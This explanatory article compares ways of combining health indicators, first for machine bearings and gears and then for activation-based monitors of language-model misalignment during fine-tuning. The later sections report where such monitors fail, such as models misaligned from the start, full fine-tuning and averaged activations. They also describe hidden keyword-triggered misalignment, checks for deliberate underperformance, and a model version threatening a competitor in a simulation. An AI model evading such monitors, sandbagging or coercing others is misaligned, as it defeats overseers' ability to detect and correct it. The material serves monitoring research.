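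The table gives the standardised readings for the bearing, their sum, and a distance explained below.

| Share of loud samples, p | Kurtosis, z | RMS, z | Sum | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 81 | 0.5 | 82 | 81 |
| 0.01 | 245 | 4.1 | 249 | 245 |
| 0.1 | 74 | 23 | 97 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 9.6 | 61 | 71 | 62 |
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The sum is lower even when knocks fill half the signal (p = 0.5) than when they fill a thousandth of it (p = 0.001). This is because RMS rises by about 61 standard deviations between those two stages, but kurtosis falls by 71.

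Any average allows this kind of offsetting. If three indicators read +9, −3 and −3, their average is 1, which looks healthy even though one of them is far outside its normal range. Adding more indicators also dilutes a fault that affects only one. Taking the maximum avoids both problems but raises more false alarms, because each indicator adds another chance of a high reading. One healthy indicator exceeds a limit of three standard deviations about 0.13% of the time, and the highest of six independent ones does so about 0.8% of the time. Taking the maximum also doesn't remove the peak. In the table, the maximum rises from 81 to 245, falls to 74 and then 61, and rises again to 90.

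### Distance from a healthy baseline

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a set of readings lies from the healthy average, taking account of how much each indicator normally varies and how they vary together. If x is the list of current readings, μ the list of healthy means, and Σ the covariance matrix of the healthy readings, then

D = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ].

*Uncertainty Quantification as a Complementary Latent Health Indicator for Remaining Useful Life* (2025) contrasts the Mahalanobis distance, D, with the ordinary Euclidean distance, which ignores variance and correlation. For two uncorrelated indicators, D is the square root of the sum of their squared z values. Squaring removes the signs, so a low reading can't offset a high one.

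However, the distance is about 81 at p = 0.001 and about 78 at p = 0.1, so it ranks the worse bearing as healthier. As the damage progresses, the distance rises to 245, falls to 62 and rises again to 90. A distance of 80 therefore fits three different severities. The distance measures only how unusual the readings are, and a slightly damaged bearing can be as unusual as a badly damaged one. For the same reason, the distance also increases when better lubrication makes a machine quieter than its baseline.

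### Recovering the damage from the two readings

Kurtosis and RMS do contain enough information to rank these bearings. In the mixture model, the variance of the signal is m = RMS² = 1 + p(r − 1). Multiplying kurtosis by m² and dividing by 3 gives a second quantity,

q = Km²/3 = 1 + p(r² − 1).

Since r² − 1 = (r − 1)(r + 1), dividing q − 1 by m − 1 cancels p and leaves r + 1. So

r = (q − 1)/(m − 1) − 1

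p = (m − 1)/(r − 1).

At the more damaged stage, kurtosis is about 25 and RMS about 3.3. These rounded values give m = 10.9, q = 988, r = 99 and p = 0.10. At the earlier stage, a kurtosis of 27 and an RMS of 1.05 give r = 96 and p = 0.001. The distance could not rank these two stages correctly, but their values of p differ by a factor of nearly 100.

The model adds information about how kurtosis and RMS change together as damage spreads. The means and covariances of readings from a healthy machine describe only how the readings vary when nothing is wrong, so a method that uses them alone cannot show that moderate kurtosis with high RMS is worse than the same kurtosis with normal RMS.

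Noise affects this calculation mainly when the damage is just starting. If the measured RMS is 0.1 too high when p is 0.1, the recovered p is still 0.10. When p is 0.001, the same error gives a recovered p of about 0.007, and an RMS that is 0.1 too low makes m less than 1, so the formulas have no valid solution. An engineer could therefore use kurtosis to detect the fault and the two formulas to grade it later.

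A wrong model also produces wrong estimates without any warning. If a heavier load raises a healthy bearing's vibration amplitude by 20%, kurtosis stays at 3 and m becomes 1.44. The formulas then give r = 1.44 and p = 1, which would indicate mild damage all around the track. This error occurs because the formulas have no term for load.

### Whitening and a single alarm threshold

Many gear indicators are strongly correlated, which makes it difficult to set an alarm threshold for their combination. Suppose an engineer adds two standardised indicators and wants one false alarm per million readings. If the indicators are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of √2, and the threshold is 6.72. If they are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is 2, and healthy readings exceed 6.72 about four times in 10,000. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Performance of Gear Fault Detection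 Algorithms* points out that this is about 390 times the intended rate.

Bechhoefer, He and Dempsey (2011), in *Gear Health Threshold Setting Based On a Probability of False Alarm*, solve this by whitening, which converts correlated indicators into uncorrelated ones with a variance of 1. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the covariance matrix Σ of the indicators on healthy gears.
2. Find the lower triangular matrix L for which LLᵀ = Σ⁻¹ (a Cholesky decomposition).
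3. Multiply the current readings by Lᵀ to get the whitened values y. (The paper prints L here, but the transpose is what removes the correlation.)
4. Combine the whitened values and scale the result so that healthy readings exceed 0.5 only at the chosen false-alarm rate.

Operators get a warning at 0.75 and an alarm at 1 for every component. For the fourth step, Bechhoefer et al. tried the maximum of the whitened values, their sum, and their norm (the square root of the sum of squares). With six indicators and a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the thresholds were 8.37 for the maximum, 24.96 for the sum and 10.88 for the norm. The health indicator based on the norm is therefore 0.5 × norm/10.88.

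They tested all three on pitted pinions from NASA's spiral bevel gear rig. The maximum and the norm were clearly more sensitive to damage than the sum, and the maximum was 15% to 25% noisier than the norm. Offsetting may explain part of the sum's weakness. Suppose two standardised indicators have a correlation of 0.98, as one pair in the study did. Whitening gives

y₁ = (z₁ − 0.98z₂)/0.199 and y₂ = z₂.

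If z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 3, then y₁ = −14.8 and y₂ = 3. The norm is 15.1, which correctly marks the pair as very unusual, since the two indicators normally move together. But the sum is −11.8, which would never set off an alarm. Listing the indicators in the opposite order would change the sum to 15.1 but leave the norm unchanged, so the norm is safer.

Whitening controls the false-alarm rate but does not make the combined reading follow severity. One pinion's reading reached only 0.5, below the warning level, although a photograph taken afterwards showed extensive pitting. The readings also spiked when the torque changed. Bechhoefer and colleagues left out the kurtosis of the residual signal, partly because it can decrease as a fault progresses. This is sensible, but it requires knowing beforehand which indicators decrease as damage grows.

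The false-alarm rate is less certain than it looks. The covariance was estimated from 400 healthy readings, 100 from each of four gears, which is too few to check a one-in-a-million rate directly. The threshold therefore depends on the assumption that healthy readings follow a Rayleigh distribution (a skewed curve with no negative values) even at the extremes.

The choice of indicators can matter more than their number. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Performance of Gear Fault Detection Algorithms* applied a similar health indicator to a pinion that developed a crack at the root of a tooth after about 24 days. With one set of six indicators, the final reading was about 0.45. Replacing several of them with indicators that had better separated a cracked gear from sound ones on a different gearbox raised it to 1.5. Using 15 indicators raised the final reading further, but also raised the healthy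 reading from 0.174 to 0.275. After correcting for this, the researchers saw no improvement over six, probably because the added indicators largely repeated what the others measured. They warn that pitting or scuffing may call for a different set.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a table of readings from many points in a machine's life and does not need labels showing which readings are healthy. It standardises each indicator over the whole table, then finds the weighted sum of the indicators with the largest variance, subject to the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum, the first principal component, serves as the health indicator.

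PCA gives a bad result when applied to the six stages of the bearing, counted equally. Kurtosis and RMS have a correlation of −0.5 over these stages, because kurtosis falls while RMS rises for most of the damage. The first component is therefore 0.71 times standardised RMS minus 0.71 times standardised kurtosis, and it accounts for 75% of the variance. Its values from p = 0 to p = 1 are −0.05, −0.7, −2.0, −0.2, 1.1 and 1.8, which place the healthy bearing next to the one at p = 0.1.

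On real machines, the largest source of variation is often how people use them. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) compared sensor channels by their contribution to the principal components and by how well they followed degradation over time. Mass flow rate and inlet temperature contributed strongly to the components but mostly reflected operating conditions. The study instead used surge margin, the compressor's distance from unstable airflow, because it followed wear much more closely.

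*Health Index Estimation Through Integration of General Knowledge with Unsupervised Learning* (Bajarunas, Baptista and colleagues, 2024) describes the same limitation. PCA and similar methods have worked on simulated turbofan engines run under constant conditions, but they work less well when changing operating conditions mask the effect of wear on sensor readings.

### Autoencoder reconstruction error

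An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input from them. Engineers train it on recordings from healthy machines, so it reconstructs those well. It reconstructs recordings from damaged machines less accurately because they contain patterns it has not learned, so the reconstruction error serves as the health indicator. The input can be a whole spectrum, so engineers do not have to choose indicators such as kurtosis in advance.

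Like the Mahalanobis distance, this error measures how unfamiliar a recording is, and unfamiliarity does not necessarily increase with damage. The error can also rise when the load or speed changes to values absent from the training data. As one remedy, Bajarunas and colleagues describe giving the network the operating conditions as an additional input, so that it can learn what healthy recordings look like under each condition.

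Tefera, Van Baelen and colleagues (2025) provide evidence of the problem in *Constraint-Guided Learning of Data-driven Health Indicator Models*. They used the Pronostia dataset, in which 17 bearings ran under excessive loads until their vibration exceeded 20 g, usually within hours. The recordings last a tenth of a second and are ten seconds apart. For each of three combinations of load and speed, the researchers trained their models on two bearings, six in total, and tested them on the other 11.

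Their basic autoencoder learned from the first 10% of each training bearing's life. The indicator was the autoencoder's error with a minus sign in front, so it should fall as a bearing wears. On six of the 17 bearings, it tended to rise over time instead. On one test bearing, it was close to −50 at about 2,500 seconds, when the bearing appeared healthiest, and again at the end of its life. On another bearing under the same load and speed, it approached −50 only near failure. A reading of −50 could therefore mean a healthy bearing or one about to fail.

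### Supervised regression

If engineers can measure damage directly, they can train a regression model on indicator readings paired with measured damage, then use it to estimate damage from new readings. Bajarunas and colleagues give crack length, tool wear and lost battery capacity as examples of damage that can be measured directly. Unlike the methods above, regression can learn that high RMS with moderate kurtosis is worse than moderate kurtosis alone.

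Even a weighted sum can work if the weights come from the right data. In the bearing example, giving standardised RMS 14 times the weight of standardised kurtosis produces readings of 0, 88, 303, 396, 864 and 1,260 at the six stages. The readings rise throughout, and the one at the first sign of damage is about six standard deviations above the healthy average. A regression on bearings with known damage could find such weights.

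But those weights depend on how violent the knocks are. If r is 1,000 instead of 100, the same weighted sum falls from about 2,550 at p = 0.001 to 1,140 at p = 0.01, and RMS would need roughly ten times as much weight to prevent this. A regression can therefore fail on a bearing with a different kind of damage, even if it fitted every bearing in its training data. The regression also needs training examples from both sides of the peak. If every example comes from early damage, it will associate high kurtosis with severe damage and rate a worn-out bearing as improving.

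For most complex machines, engineers have no such measurements of damage, so researchers have replaced them with general assumptions about how damage develops.

### Models trained to move in one direction

The most common assumption is that damage never decreases. A model trains on complete records of machines that ran to failure, along with the time of each recording, and a penalty discourages its damage estimate from decreasing over time. This training doesn't require measurements of the damage itself.

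Sun and colleagues add a term of this kind to an autoencoder's loss. If yₖ is the health indicator for recording k, which rises with damage in their version, the term is the average of

(yₖ − yₖ₋₁ − 10)².

This loss term discourages falls, but it is smallest when the indicator rises by exactly 10 at every step. It therefore also penalises the sudden acceleration that many bearings show near failure. The other loss terms work against this, so the final curve need not be straight.

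Tefera and colleagues instead added an output for the health indicator to an autoencoder and constrained that output during training. It had to stay between 1 (healthy) and 0 (failed), start near 1, fall over time, and end near 0. It also could not fall much between two recordings unless the vibration energy had changed. Whenever the output broke one of these rules, the algorithm added a correction large enough to outweigh the reconstruction loss.

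They scored each method by the rank correlation between its output and time, averaged over ten random seeds. A score of −1 means the output falls steadily. The table shows their results averaged over the training and test bearings. The method in the last row replaces the constraints with a conventional penalty for readings in the wrong order.

| Method | Training bearings | Test bearings |
|---|---|---|
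| Basic autoencoder | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Constraints, without the rule that output must fall | −0.55 | −0.17 |
| All constraints | −0.97 | −0.23 |
| All constraints except the energy rule | −0.97 | −0.53 |
| Penalty for wrong order | −0.99 | −0.64 |

With all the constraints, the output fell almost perfectly on the training bearings but only weakly on the test bearings. On three of the 11 test bearings it tended to rise, with correlations of 0.16, 0.32 and 0.34. Requiring the output to fall made a large difference on the training bearings but hardly any on the test bearings. Results also varied with the random seed. One test bearing had an average correlation of −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.49, so its output could rise or fall depending on the seed.

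Tefera and colleagues emphasise that the constrained model, unlike the basic autoencoder, gave smoother curves on a common scale. But dropping the energy rule improved the trend on most test bearings. However, the correlation with time can miss what happens just before failure. For the test bearing that returned to −50, the correlation was −0.73 for the basic autoencoder and only −0.09 for the constrained model, yet the constrained model's output fell as failure approached, while the basic autoencoder's rose.

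A penalty during training can't remove the ambiguity of a single recording. Once trained, the constrained model computes its output from one tenth of a second of vibration. If the network can't distinguish an early recording from a late one, it has to give them the same value, however strong the penalty was. On a training bearing, it can use incidental differences between the two recordings to order them correctly, but those differences may not exist on another bearing. Sun and colleagues also train their indicator to be predictable from its own past values, but the finished network still computes each value from the current recording.

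Frequent changes in operating conditions also shift the distribution of the data and weaken the monotonic relationship that such a model has learned, as *Domain-Adaptive Health Indicator Learning with Degradation-Stage Synchronized Sampling and Cross-Domain Autoencoder* (2026) explains. The assumption that health only declines is not always correct. Bajarunas and colleagues note that batteries can briefly regain some capacity while resting. A model whose output can only fall would hide this real recovery.

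### Models that use the history of the readings

A state model keeps a running estimate of the machine's condition and updates it with each reading. The model specifies the probability that the condition changes between readings and the distribution of readings expected in each condition. Because each estimate builds on the previous one, the same reading can lead to different conclusions depending on the earlier readings.

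Suppose bearing damage has an early, middle and late stage. The average reading is 6 in the early and late stages and 8 in the middle stage, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each. Between inspections, the bearing has a 20% chance of moving to the next stage, and it can't move back. An engineer who knows the bearing starts in the early stage then gets readings of 7.9 and 6.1. For each reading, the model first updates the probability of each stage using the chances of moving. It then multiplies each probability by how likely that stage is to produce the reading, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

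After the reading of 7.9, the probability of the middle stage is 99.7%. After the last reading, 6.1, the probability of the late stage is 98.5%. A reading of 6.1 fits the early and late stages equally well, but the bearing has almost certainly already left the early stage.

If the engineer misses the inspection that gave 7.9, the final reading of 6.1 gives the late stage a probability of only 6%. The result also depends on the assumption that damage can't heal. If a system in the middle stage had a 20% chance of recovering and a 20% chance of getting worse, the readings of 7.9 and 6.1 would leave the early and late stages almost equally likely.

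### Three indicators on one bearing

In *Prognostics of Rolling Element Bearings based on Cyclostationarity-based Indicators and Kalman filter* (2025), Li, Mantas and colleagues used several indicators to determine when a fault began and a state model to forecast the failure. They ran one bearing for about 400 hours, at speeds up to 3,000 revolutions per minute and loads up to 12 kilonewtons, until its outer race failed. They made 4,023 recordings, one every six minutes.

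All three indicators measure how strongly the vibration repeats at the rate balls pass a defect in the outer race. The first uses correlation, which grows with the strength of the vibration. The second uses coherence, which divides by that strength and stays between 0 and 1. The third uses coherence within a narrow band of frequencies where the fault is most visible. For each indicator, the researchers fitted a probability distribution to the first 1,000 recordings and dated the fault to when five consecutive readings exceeded an upper limit of that distribution.

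| Indicator | Start of fault (recording) | Time before end of test (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 3,832 | 19 |
| Coherence | 1,815 | 221 |
| Coherence in a narrow band | 3,829 | 19 |

Li and colleagues chose recording 3,832, the latest of the three alarms, from the combined behaviour of the three indicators and call this choice conservative. Waiting for every indicator to agree reduces false alarms, but it also delays the alarm until the least sensitive indicator responds. Li and colleagues treat the alarm at 1,815 as premature, and the agreement between the other two indicators supports this. However, they did not open the bearing at that point, so the alarm could have been an early sign of real damage. One bearing is too few to show how often the combination would prevent a false alarm or delay a real one.

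The coherence indicator responded early but stopped changing before the bearing failed. Dividing by the strength of the vibration probably limits this indicator late in the damage, much as it limits kurtosis. The correlation indicator kept rising sharply, so the researchers used it alone for the forecast.

The forecast came from Kalman filters, which are state models for a quantity that varies continuously. The state consisted of a damage level x and a growth rate b, with

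xₙ = xₙ₋₁eᵇ + noise

yₙ = xₙ + noise

where yₙ is the indicator at recording n. At each step, a filter predicts the next level, compares it with the reading, and corrects its estimate. The second equation treats the indicator as the damage itself plus noise, so this model cannot tell which side of a peak the bearing is on. If the indicator fell for long enough, the estimated damage would fall with it. To handle a peak, the equation would have to be yₙ = f(xₙ) + noise, where f is a curve that rises and falls. The researchers avoided most of this problem by choosing an indicator that mostly rises, although they note that it can fall temporarily when the damaged surface becomes polished.

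They compared three filters. The best, an adaptive kernel Kalman filter, had an average error of 108 recordings, or about 11 hours, in estimating remaining life. The other two had average errors of 40 and 66 hours. Even the best error is large, because the chosen start of the fault was only 19 hours before the end of the test. The researchers also calculated an accuracy score that gives more weight to later forecasts and equals 1 if every forecast is perfect. The best filter scored −0.05, slightly worse than the 0 it would have scored by forecasting immediate failure at every step.

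## Combined monitoring of language models during fine-tuning

Supervised regression needs examples of known damage, which are rare for helicopter gearboxes but fairly easy to produce for language models. A developer can deliberately fine-tune a copy of a model on harmful data, score its behaviour at every checkpoint, and fit a regression to the results. Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor this way. It uses the model's internal activity, so once calibrated it can assess a checkpoint without sampling answers or using a judge.

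### Persona vectors

The monitor builds on persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. When a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that Chen and colleagues prompted a model to show a trait, such as evil, and then to suppress it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases.

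A researcher can use the vector as an indicator by measuring how far fine-tuning has moved the activations along it. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that this shift correlated strongly with how strongly the fine-tuned model expressed the trait. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that Chen's team could also use the vectors to identify training data that would induce a trait.

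*Where is the Mind?* suggests why a shift might appear even on prompts unrelated to the trait. Fine-tuning can have the effect of adding a constant vector b to the activations, whatever the prompt. If b = αv, where v is the persona vector, a researcher can measure α just as well from a question about music as from one related to the trait.

The indicator also requires v to keep its meaning during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides evidence that persona vectors do so in OLMo 3. Vectors extracted early in pretraining could still strengthen the same traits in the finished Instruct model when researchers added them to its activations.

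*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a similar indicator, a "toxic persona" feature that distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones. It sometimes predicted misalignment before sampled answers showed any.

An indicator based on a single direction can also fail. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code. Training with LoRA moved the model along the persona direction, but training every weight on the same data (full fine-tuning) did not. The similarity between the model's overall drift and the persona direction weakened as the LoRA rank increased, and its sign reversed under full fine-tuning. If a model became misaligned without moving along the persona direction, this indicator could stay flat or fall.

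*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) proposes that the persona is sometimes a shortcut for learning a covert task, in which case removing its direction prevents misalignment. When the training data are openly harmful, the persona may be only part of a broader change, and removing its direction can increase misalignment. In one full fine-tuning run, steering the model away from the persona direction raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%.

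### How the trait-space monitor works

Nghiem and colleagues track seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each trait, write five instructions that express it and five that contradict it, and pair each with the same 30 questions. This gives 150 activations of each kind from the original model, all read at one chosen layer just before the model answers.
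2. Subtract the average of the second kind, h₋, from the average of the first, h₊, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the trait's direction, d = (h₊ − h₋)/‖h₊ − h₋‖.
3. At each checkpoint k, run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average the activations to get hₖ. The drift along each trait is (hₖ − h₀)·d/‖h₀‖, where h₀ is the same average for the original model.
4. Give the seven drifts to a regression that predicts the emergent-misalignment rate, and raise an alarm if the prediction is above 6%.

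Dividing by ‖h₀‖ puts the models on a common scale, since the size of their activations varies by a factor of about 80.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with LoRA. They trained each model on each dataset with three seeds, using 1,000 examples for two epochs and saving 13 checkpoints per run. For each model, they calibrated a separate regression on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture with some answers to harmful requests. They then tested it on three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with negative associations. The test runs produced 468 checkpoints.

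They measured the actual misalignment rate at every checkpoint by sampling one answer to each of 72 open questions and having GPT-4o judge the answers, leaving out refusals, code and incoherent text. They labeled a checkpoint dangerous if its rate was above 6%, and 217 checkpoints met this criterion. Five misaligned answers out of 72 are enough to exceed the threshold, and the standard error at 6% is 2.8 points, so labels near the threshold are unreliable. But switching the judge to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same label for the final checkpoint of all 36 test runs. The monitor's decisions also agreed 96.4% of the time with a separate 140-question safety test.

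### What seven traits add to one

The table compares the seven traits with single indicators. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous checkpoints that the monitor missed, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe checkpoints that it flagged.

| Indicator | Regression | False negatives (%) | False positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Seven traits | Ridge | 16.6 | 21.1 |
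| Persona vector (evil) | Ridge | 3.7 | 25.5 |
| Main drift axis | Random forest | 18.9 | 4.8 |
| Total size of drift | Random forest | 24.0 | 2.0 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0 | 15.9 |

Training loss does worst, presumably because it measures how well the model fits its training data, harmful or not. The total size of drift has a similar weakness, since harmless training also changes the activations.

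The main drift axis is the first principal component of the seven drifts at the end of the calibration runs, and accounts for 78.6% of their variance. Dangerous runs move along it towards lower harmlessness and helpfulness and higher power-seeking. But the axis alone misses ten times as many dangerous checkpoints as the full set of traits, because the direction in which models vary most is not necessarily the one that best predicts misalignment.

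Much of the improvement depends on the type of regression. With ridge regression, which uses a weighted sum of the drifts, the seven traits do barely better than the main axis alone, which has a false-negative rate of 19.4% with the same method. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each dividing checkpoints by thresholds on particular traits. It can therefore learn that a drop in harmlessness is dangerous only when combined with certain other changes.

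A single well-chosen trait, honesty, missed six of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, compared with four for all seven traits together. However, Nghiem and colleagues' comparison of trait subsets gives no false-positive rate for honesty alone. The persona vector also missed few dangerous checkpoints but flagged a quarter of the safe ones, which shows why that rate matters. With a random forest, the persona vector's false-positive rate fell to 8.4%, but its false-negative rate rose to 14.7%.

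Choosing the right traits in advance is difficult. Of all sets of three traits, harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness had the best worst-case performance on the calibration data, yet they missed 63 dangerous checkpoints in the test, including every one from Llama. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility gave the same decisions as all seven traits. The main benefit of using all seven may be that a developer doesn't have to guess which traits will matter for a particular model. But the traits do have to concern alignment. Seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

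### Equal drift with different levels of misalignment

Two Llama runs both moved about 0.49 along the main axis, but the misalignment rate was 4.0% for the run on insecure code and 29.2% for the run on subtle misinformation. A monitor that used only this axis would give both the same prediction. The runs differed on the individual traits, so a monitor that used all seven drifts could distinguish them, much as RMS distinguishes two bearings with the same kurtosis. Their total drift may also differ, since they match only on the main axis.

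In a larger experiment, Nghiem and colleagues varied only the content of the training answers. They took a dataset that encourages reckless behaviour in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They then trained each model separately on the dangerous answers and on the safe ones, with three seeds each.

Misalignment reached 7.4% to 26.4% in the models trained on dangerous answers, but stayed below 0.5% in the others. Safe training still caused considerable drift. In Llama, this drift was 72% as large as the drift from dangerous training, but the predicted misalignment rate was 21% as high. In Qwen, the drift was 65% as large and the predicted rate was 39% as high.

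Across all checkpoints in this experiment, the monitor had a false-negative rate of 6.2% and a false-positive rate of 0.9%. The six checkpoints it missed had measured misalignment rates between 6.1% and 8.3%, so sampling noise in the labels could explain some of the misses. But four of the six came from Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints. The monitor therefore responds to harmful content and not just to training, but it is less reliable for a model whose misalignment stays near the threshold.

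### When the alarm comes

The monitor usually detects misalignment when it appears, not before. Of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the alarm came early in four, at the same checkpoint as the danger in 16, and late in four. Alarms ranged from 20 training steps before the danger to 10 steps after it, with an average lead time of 0.4 steps. Checkpoints were ten steps apart, so one alarm must have been two checkpoints early and the other seven mistimed alarms must have been off by one.

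The monitor's five false positives and four false negatives appear to be these same early and late checkpoints. None of the 12 runs that stayed safe set off an alarm. On this test, the monitor therefore separated dangerous runs from safe ones perfectly, with only small errors in timing.

Ten steps can still be too long to wait. In medical fine-tuning runs by Schreiber and Goldstein, every model's last safe checkpoint came at step 4 or earlier. Steps are not directly comparable between the two studies, because the amount of data per step and the learning rate can differ. Still, a developer would need to know roughly how fast misalignment can develop before choosing how often to check.

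More frequent checks are practical because each needs only 115 prompts and no generated answers. Most of the work is in calibration, which took 12 runs for each model, with 13 checkpoints per run and 72 answers per checkpoint, or 11,232 answers to generate and judge. Scoring every checkpoint of a single run directly would take 936 answers. A developer with the same needs would therefore have to monitor more than 12 further runs before the monitor reduced the total number of answers needed. Nghiem and colleagues intend the monitor as a way to decide, with little computation, which checkpoints need a full behavioural test.

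### Where the monitor fails

The test data resembled the calibration data. Both test datasets that made models dangerous consisted of harmful advice, and one included medical advice, as the calibration data did. When the researchers removed bad medical advice from the calibration data and tested the monitor on it instead, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma.

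The monitor can generalise if its calibration data include enough dangerous examples of other kinds. When the researchers removed all harmful advice from the calibration data but added the extreme-sports and number-sequence data, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in runs on harmful advice. Without the extreme-sports data, it missed 68.0%, partly because a random forest can only average the values it saw during calibration. Without those data, Qwen and Gemma had no calibration checkpoints above 6%, so the prediction could never exceed the alarm threshold. Mistral had 65 such checkpoints, and its monitor missed only 1.9%.

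The table below gives results for other changes in conditions. For the 14-billion-parameter models, "borrowed" calibration means the monitor was calibrated only on the four smaller models.

| Condition | False negatives (%) | False positives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Reworded instructions for extracting the traits | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 21.7 | 0.0 |
| Phi-4 14B, borrowed calibration | 0.0 | 7.4 |
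| Qwen2.5-14B, borrowed calibration | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, its own calibration | 16.4 | 0.0 |
| Model already misaligned at the start | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Under full fine-tuning on harmful advice, models drifted in nearly the same direction as with LoRA, unlike the 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code. But the drift levelled off within ten steps, compared with about 60 for LoRA, and from then on the size of the drift no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have reduced the false negatives to 8.9%, but the researchers needed labels from the full fine-tuning runs to find that threshold.

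The monitor calibrated on other models worked on Phi-4 but never gave a correct alarm on Qwen2.5-14B, even though the calibration models included a smaller Qwen model. A developer could not have predicted from the model family which of the two models it would work on.

Long runs caused the opposite problem. Over 626 steps of harmless training on Alpaca, so much drift accumulated that an alarm based on the main axis alone flagged about 69% of safe checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues corrected this by adding a long harmless run to the calibration data and giving the regression the step number and the average drift per step. The monitor then caught every dangerous checkpoint in long runs on financial advice, with a false-positive rate of at most 2.8% for any model. However, the results were sensitive to the alarm threshold. Raising it from a predicted probability of 50% to 60% made the monitor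 miss 26.4% of Llama's dangerous checkpoints, and lowering it to 40% made it flag 25.0% of Qwen's safe ones. Replacing the main axis with all seven traits worsened these long-run results for some models.

The monitor probably failed on models that were already misaligned because it measures change from a baseline, h₀. If h₀ comes from a misaligned model, an equally misaligned checkpoint shows almost no drift. NASA's gear indicator similarly lost sensitivity when it restarted its average on a damaged gear. Recalibrating the monitor on misaligned models did not solve the problem. With the threshold for danger at 6%, the recalibrated monitor would flag practically everything. It worked best when the researchers raised the threshold to 22%, but it still missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones. A developer therefore needs another way to establish that the original model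 is sound.

### Averages that hide individual prompts

An average can stay within its limit while a model becomes less safe on some prompts. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, study this in the loss that developers use to preserve safety during fine-tuning. For a prompt with a safe answer y, they define the degradation as

Δ = log p₀(y) − log p(y)

where p₀ is the probability of y under the original model and p its probability under the fine-tuned one. A common defence limits the average of Δ over a set of safety prompts. Suppose that Δ is 2 on ten prompts out of 100, so that the safe answer has become about seven times less likely on each, and −0.2 on the other 90. The average is only 0.02, because small improvements on most prompts offset large losses on a few.

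Entesari and Fazlyab prove that the problem can occur even without such offsetting. If four prompts have a Δ of 2 and the other 96 have a Δ of 0, no prompt improves, but the average is 0.08, which would satisfy a limit of 0.1. The proof does not show how often such cases occur in practice.

They propose limiting the share of prompts on which Δ exceeds a tolerance τ to at most α. A count of prompts changes in jumps, which gradient-based training cannot follow, so they limit the average of a smoother quantity:

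max(0, 1 + β(Δ − τ)).

This expression is never smaller than the count it replaces. In the main experiments, τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 0.05, so it simplifies to max(0, 10Δ). The method therefore still limits an average, but improvements count as zero, so they cannot offset losses. The limit also ensures that Δ exceeds 0.1 on at most 5% of the prompts.

The trait-space monitor could also miss local changes because it averages activations over 115 neutral prompts. If activations shifted on five of the prompts and stayed the same on the rest, the average would move by only 4% of that shift.

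*Knowingly Wrong* describes models for which this could matter. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained models to be misaligned only when the prompt contained certain keywords or resembled the training context. They found that later harmless fine-tuning could hide the misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact on prompts like those in the training data. Such a model would appear to recover on a curve of average misalignment. A developer could check for hidden misalignment by scoring prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data separately from general ones.

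### What developers track

AI companies also use many measures together, although their published comparisons mostly involve a few versions of a model. Anthropic ran about 2,300 automated investigations of Claude Mythos Preview. In each, one model probed Mythos Preview in simulated scenarios and another scored its behaviour on several dozen dimensions, including cooperation with misuse, refusal of harmless requests, and how often it mentioned being tested.

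Some of the outside evidence in the same system card comes from earlier versions of the model. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, placed one of these versions in a simulated competition between vending-machine businesses. The model was substantially more aggressive than two previous Claude models, and threatened to cut off a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices. Anthropic could not give Andon Labs access to the final version, but expected it to behave at least modestly better because it did better on related internal tests. Because the simulation was not repeated with the final version, it is uncertain whether the aggression declined.

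To follow how dangerous capabilities developed during training, Anthropic also evaluated several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 with safety training, several without it, and the final candidate. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Anthropic says it checked 1,000 transcripts from these tests for refusals and deliberate underperformance. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, the final one, and other versions. Checking a mixed sample can reveal whether these behaviours occur, but a single rate calculated from it could not show whether they were becoming more common.

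Customers who fine-tune a model through a provider's interface usually have less information than the provider does. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend that providers give customers access to intermediate checkpoints and add automatic alerts for shifts towards misalignment, because the validation loss that customers already receive does not reveal them. A provider can read the model's activations, so it could use a trait-space monitor for these alerts, but it would have to calibrate the monitor for each model and training method it offers.

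## How to validate a combined metric

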